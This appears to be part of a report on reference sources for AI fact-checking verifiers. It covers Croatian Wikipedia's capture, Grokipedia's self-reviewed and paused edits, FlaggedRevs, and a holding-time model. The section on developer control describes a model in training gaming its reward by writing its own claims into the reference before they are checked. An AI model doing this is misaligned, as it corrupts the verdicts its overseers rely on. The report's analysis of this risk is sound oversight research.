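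The expert's assessment, published in June 2021, concluded that a group of administrators had held undue control from at least 2011 to 2020 and had intentionally distorted articles to match the views of the Croatian radical right. The group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a passage quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Its members recruited like-minded contributors, banned dissenters and manipulated the elections in which editors choose administrators.

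Throughout this period, anyone who had not been blocked could propose an edit, and anyone could read the log. But the group controlled reversals and local appeals, so although the log was public, more than a decade of complaints brought no remedy. The assessment also blamed the wider movement. It found that discussions on the movement's central site had failed to resolve the problem and that editors had no adequate alternative, as Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia*.

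The assessment recommended that the Croatian edition rebuild its governance, choose administrators jointly with its sister editions and consider merging with them. Editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles, though the assessment warned that the banned administrators might try again under new names. The number of people making at least five edits a month had risen above 200 by early 2022 but was about 135 in July 2024. The edition is still separate. A Foundation official told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of splitting such a community, but did not promise regular checks.

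The assessment traced the capture partly to the split, which had let editors sort themselves by political view. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) notes that the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions did not appear to have been captured, and looks for the explanation in how each edition governed itself. That seems right, but it is hard to isolate a cause by comparing one captured edition with three others.

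A general test of accuracy might not have found the problem. In a 2011 study by Kubelka and Šoštarić, experts rated 91 per cent of a random sample of the edition's articles as neutral and 2 per cent as clearly not neutral. The sample dates from early in the period of control, so later articles may have been worse. But a group that cares about one war and a few political subjects can leave most of an encyclopaedia alone. A verifier that used this edition would have handled chemistry well and passed false claims about Jasenovac. Comparing its Jasenovac article with those in other languages would have been a better test than sampling.

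### Official registers

When one institution decides a fact, as the regulator does for drug D's limit, its register is the natural reference. Trained staff maintain the register under a legal duty, and there is usually a formal route of appeal. It is also much harder for an outsider to alter.

An official register's typical failure is delay. If a clerk mistypes a limit, a pharmacist who notices has to wait for the office to correct it. Registers also cover only what the authority is responsible for, and many show only the current entry. A verifier's maintainers should therefore save dated copies, or they won't be able to tell which past verdicts to recall. A government that wants a false entry can order one, and its officials may then be the only people able to reverse it.

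### A reference owned by an AI company

Grokipedia is an encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched in October 2025. The company's Grok model writes articles and decides on suggested changes, which lets the site cover many subjects and handle changes quickly. The site grew from about 885,000 articles to over 6 million, and in the early months the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

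A person who wants a correction has to persuade the model. Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026) describes a volunteer who set out to correct a false entry by showing Grok the journalist's own blog post. Anybody with a convincing but false blog post could use the same method.

Grok increasingly reviews its own suggestions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the model had come to supply more than three quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70 per cent of those from people, so it doesn't approve everything it proposes, but these rates don't show whether it accepts the right ones. On 31 January 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, one day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

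DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages with suggested edits and found no decision after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the article texts had changed. The SpaceX page did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. xAI had not announced a pause. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was processing suggestions again by 30 September. The next day, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a redesigned page of live edits.

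The pause therefore lasted about five months. If each fact changes once every four years on average, as in the earlier illustration, a reference that was fully current in April would have been about 10 per cent out of date by the end of the pause.

The log was also unreliable. PolitiFact noted that at launch readers could not see what edits anybody had made. The site later added a log to each article, but a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026 apparently broke the links between old suggestions and the text they referred to. Many suggestions that the log had listed as accepted then appeared as rejected. This happened to nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article seemed to contain them. Nothing suggests that xAI meant to mislead, but an auditor who trusted the log would have been wrong about which edits the encyclopaedia had accepted.

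### A verifier that rewrites its own reference

A verifier can also maintain its reference without people. When it finds no record for a claim, or only an old one, it searches the web and stores the answer. This is the quickest of the four arrangements, and it covers subjects that no editor has thought of.

A verifier that can update its own reference typically fails by turning one bad search into a lasting record. If it searched for the Ukrainian town of Volnoye and found only Russian reports of its capture, it would store the capture as a fact. An error in a search result used for one verdict affects only that verdict, but if 50 later verdicts rely on the stored record, all 50 will be wrong. The mistake is also harder to notice because those verdicts are consistent with each other.

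In a safer design, the search can only propose changes to the reference. Its results go into a separate store with their source and date, and the verifier labels any verdict that depends on them as provisional. Another party decides which results enter the reference.

### AI-written text in the reference

When a reference contains AI-written text, a verifier may check a model's claims against mistakes made by another model, or by the same one. Wikipedia's editors have tried to keep such text out. In March 2026 the English edition prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. The German edition had adopted its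 own ban in February with a majority of almost two thirds, as heise online reports in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The English rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from other editions. According to the rule, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), even a model asked for small corrections can change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. This error is particularly hard for a verifier to catch because the sentence is fluent and its citation is real. Translation could also carry an error from one edition to another, and the two would then seem to confirm each other.

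It is unclear how much AI text gets past Wikipedia's rules. According to LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025), some editors will probably keep using AI tools, in both good and bad faith. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, spot-checks their work for invented citations, as it describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer.

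Better evidence exists that AI text reaches other AI systems through Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of the site in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. If ChatGPT repeats a false claim from Grokipedia and a verifier checks it on the open web, the search may return the same page, which the verifier will count as support. The citation counts show that AI systems cite Grokipedia, but not that verifiers then treat its pages as support, or how many of the cited statements were false. Grokipedia also copied many of its articles from Wikipedia, so treating agreement between the two as confirmation often counts one source twice.

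### Should the checked party control the reference?

The circular case is most obvious when the same company makes the model and keeps the reference. The argument against allowing this has four premises:

1. A verdict is useful evidence about a model only if neither the model nor its developer can decide what the verdict will be.
2. Whoever approves and reverses changes to the reference can decide the verdict on any claim it covers.
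3. Developers gain from favourable verdicts, and training on verdicts pushes a model towards whatever earns them.
4. Outsiders will not reliably notice and undo changes made for that reason.

Therefore neither the model nor its developer should control the reference.

Premise 1 seems to hold for public scores, though a developer may reasonably use its own reference for private testing. Premise 2 holds even if the developer never writes anything false, because it also determines verdicts when it leaves a record out of date.

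Premise 3 describes an incentive and is not evidence that any particular developer has cheated. A model in training can exploit this incentive without intending to. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that the reference supports, and the model can add records. If the model happens to store its claims before the verifier checks them, it earns the full reward whether they are true or false, and training then makes that behaviour more common. The argument also holds without any incentive, because a model that writes both the answers and the reference will tend to make the same mistakes in both, and the verifier will not catch them.

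Premise 4 is the weakest because it depends on who holds the other powers. With a complete public log and an independent appeal, outsiders could catch many self-serving changes. The Grokipedia case shows that the log also needs to be copied elsewhere. DiResta and Robertson could detect the altered entries because researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had saved the earlier versions.

So the argument supports only the conclusion that somebody other than the developer should rule on disputed changes, hear appeals and keep a copy of the log. The developer may still propose changes, pay for the reference and run its computers.

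Outsiders do not have to approve every change. Volunteers could not approve changes to 6 million articles in three minutes each, and slow outside review would leave the reference out of date. Auditors can instead check a random sample. If 1 per cent of a developer's changes were self-serving, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. Random checks are poor at finding rare, well-chosen changes, however. If there were ten in 100,000, the same 300 checks would find one only about 3 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore also examine every change that turns a verdict on the developer's own model from "refuted" to "supported". These changes matter most for the model's score, and they will usually make up a small part of the full log.

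A more serious objection is that a leading model may know more than the people reviewing it. Unassisted experts in the DeepFact study often mislabelled claims, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians could not. Letting volunteers decide could therefore make the reference worse.

Expertise is a good reason to let the model propose changes and argue for them, but a weaker reason to let it approve them, because a proposer can often supply evidence that a less expert party can check. A Lean proof is the clearest case, since people can run the checker even if they couldn't have found the proof. For the limit on drug D, they can check the regulator's notice, which pharmacological expertise can't replace. The objection still holds where nobody outside the company can assess the evidence. The only good solution I can see there is to report the verdict and disclose that the developer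 controls the record.

Independence from the developer does not make a reference trustworthy by itself, either. No AI company controlled the Croatian Wikipedia.

### What happens when editors review changes first

Every outside check takes time, and during that time the reference may be wrong. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Wikipedia editions that introduced a system of review before publication, called FlaggedRevs. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) covers 17 of these editions for a year before and a year after the change. Under FlaggedRevs, edits by trusted users appear at once. Edits by unregistered and new users wait until a trusted volunteer accepts them, and readers see the last accepted version until then.

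The researchers measured monthly counts in standard deviations so that large and small editions carried equal weight. The number of visible edits that editors later rejected fell by 1.78 standard deviations for unregistered users and by 1.27 for all users together. A fall was almost guaranteed, because an edit rejected in the queue never becomes visible. The measure also counts any edit that editors reversed as bad, so in a captured edition the removal of correct edits would count as a success.

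The side effects are more informative, since many people had expected review to drive contributors away. Edits by unregistered users fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues call this drop not significant after correction for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the effect is probably real. They found no clear drop in the other groups and no clear change in the share of edits that editors rejected. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return. Among registered newcomers whose first edits were rejected, the estimated return rate was 67 per cent before the change and about 2 per cent lower afterwards. For monthly counts, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out moderate harm.

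The median delay for edits by unregistered users was two hours in the German edition, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days in the Russian edition, which had 2,422. If the regulator lowered the limit for drug D, an unregistered pharmacist's correction could wait two weeks in the Russian edition while the old dose stayed on display. Review also does not prevent false edits by trusted users, so it would not have stopped the Croatian administrators. It does help against edits timed just before a snapshot, if the snapshot contains the last accepted version of each page instead of the latest one.

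### How long to hold a change

A simple model, devised for this report with invented numbers, illustrates when waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose the maintainers hold every change for h days and then publish it unless a reviewer has identified it as a forgery. Genuine changes arrive at a rate of λ a day, and each day of delay to one of them costs S. Forged changes arrive at a rate of φ a day, and each does harm H if published. Reviewers catch forgeries at a rate of μ a day, so a forgery survives the holding period with probability e^(−μh). The average cost per day is

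C(h) = λSh + φHe^(−μh)

The first term is the cost of delaying genuine changes, and the second is the harm from forgeries that get through. The cost is lowest when one more moment of waiting costs as much as it saves, which happens when λS = φHμe^(−μh). Solving for h gives the best holding time:

h = (1/μ) ln(φHμ/(λS))

If the result is negative, the maintainers should publish at once.

Suppose there is one forgery for every ten genuine changes (φ/λ = 0.1), and reviewers catch forgeries at a rate of one a day. If a published forgery does as much harm as delaying a genuine change by 50 days (H/S = 50), the best holding time is ln 5, or about 1.6 days. Holding changes for that long reduces the total harm per genuine change from 5S to about 2.6S, though one forgery in five still gets through. If H/S is 10, the best holding time is zero.

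| Rate at which reviewers catch forgeries | H/S = 10 | H/S = 50 | H/S = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a day | 0 | 0 | 11.5 days |
| 1 a day | 0 | 1.6 days | 3.9 days |
| 8 a day | 6 hours | 11 hours | 18 hours |

Slow reviewers do not always justify a longer wait. When they work at a rate of 0.2 a day and H/S = 50, they catch so few forgeries that waiting does more harm than it prevents, and hiring reviewers is more useful than extending the delay.

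In FlaggedRevs, by contrast, a reviewer can release a genuine edit before any fixed period ends. If reviewers judge correctly and reach genuine and forged changes at the same rate μ, the simpler rule is to hold every change until somebody reviews it if φHμ is greater than λS, and otherwise to publish at once. In the example with H/S = 50 and μ = 1, the loss per genuine change falls to S. If there is one forgery for every ten genuine changes and delays follow the same random pattern, holding edits at the German median delay of two hours would be justified if a forgery did more harm than delaying a genuine change by about 1.2 days. At the Russian median of 13 days, a forgery would have to do more harm than a delay of about 190 days.

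The power to reverse changes matters here too, because H depends on how long a forgery stays published. Suppose a false dose does harm equal to 5S a day and stays up for ten days, so H/S = 50. If the maintainers can find and reverse it within two days, H/S falls to 10, and the best fixed holding time drops from 1.6 days to zero. Spending money on quick reversal can therefore make the reference safer and more current.

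The model treats the rate of forgery as fixed, but attackers may respond to the maintainers by submitting more forgeries when reviewers are busy or flooding the queue to slow genuine changes. The model also assigns every change the same harm from delay and the same harm from forgery, which is unrealistic for medicines. When a regulator lowers a dose limit, delay can expose patients to an unsafe dose, whereas a forged reduction mostly leads to undertreatment. These risks are usually reversed when a regulator raises a limit. The maintainers could publish reductions at once and hold increases for review, but they would need to hold both for drugs that are dangerous when underdosed.
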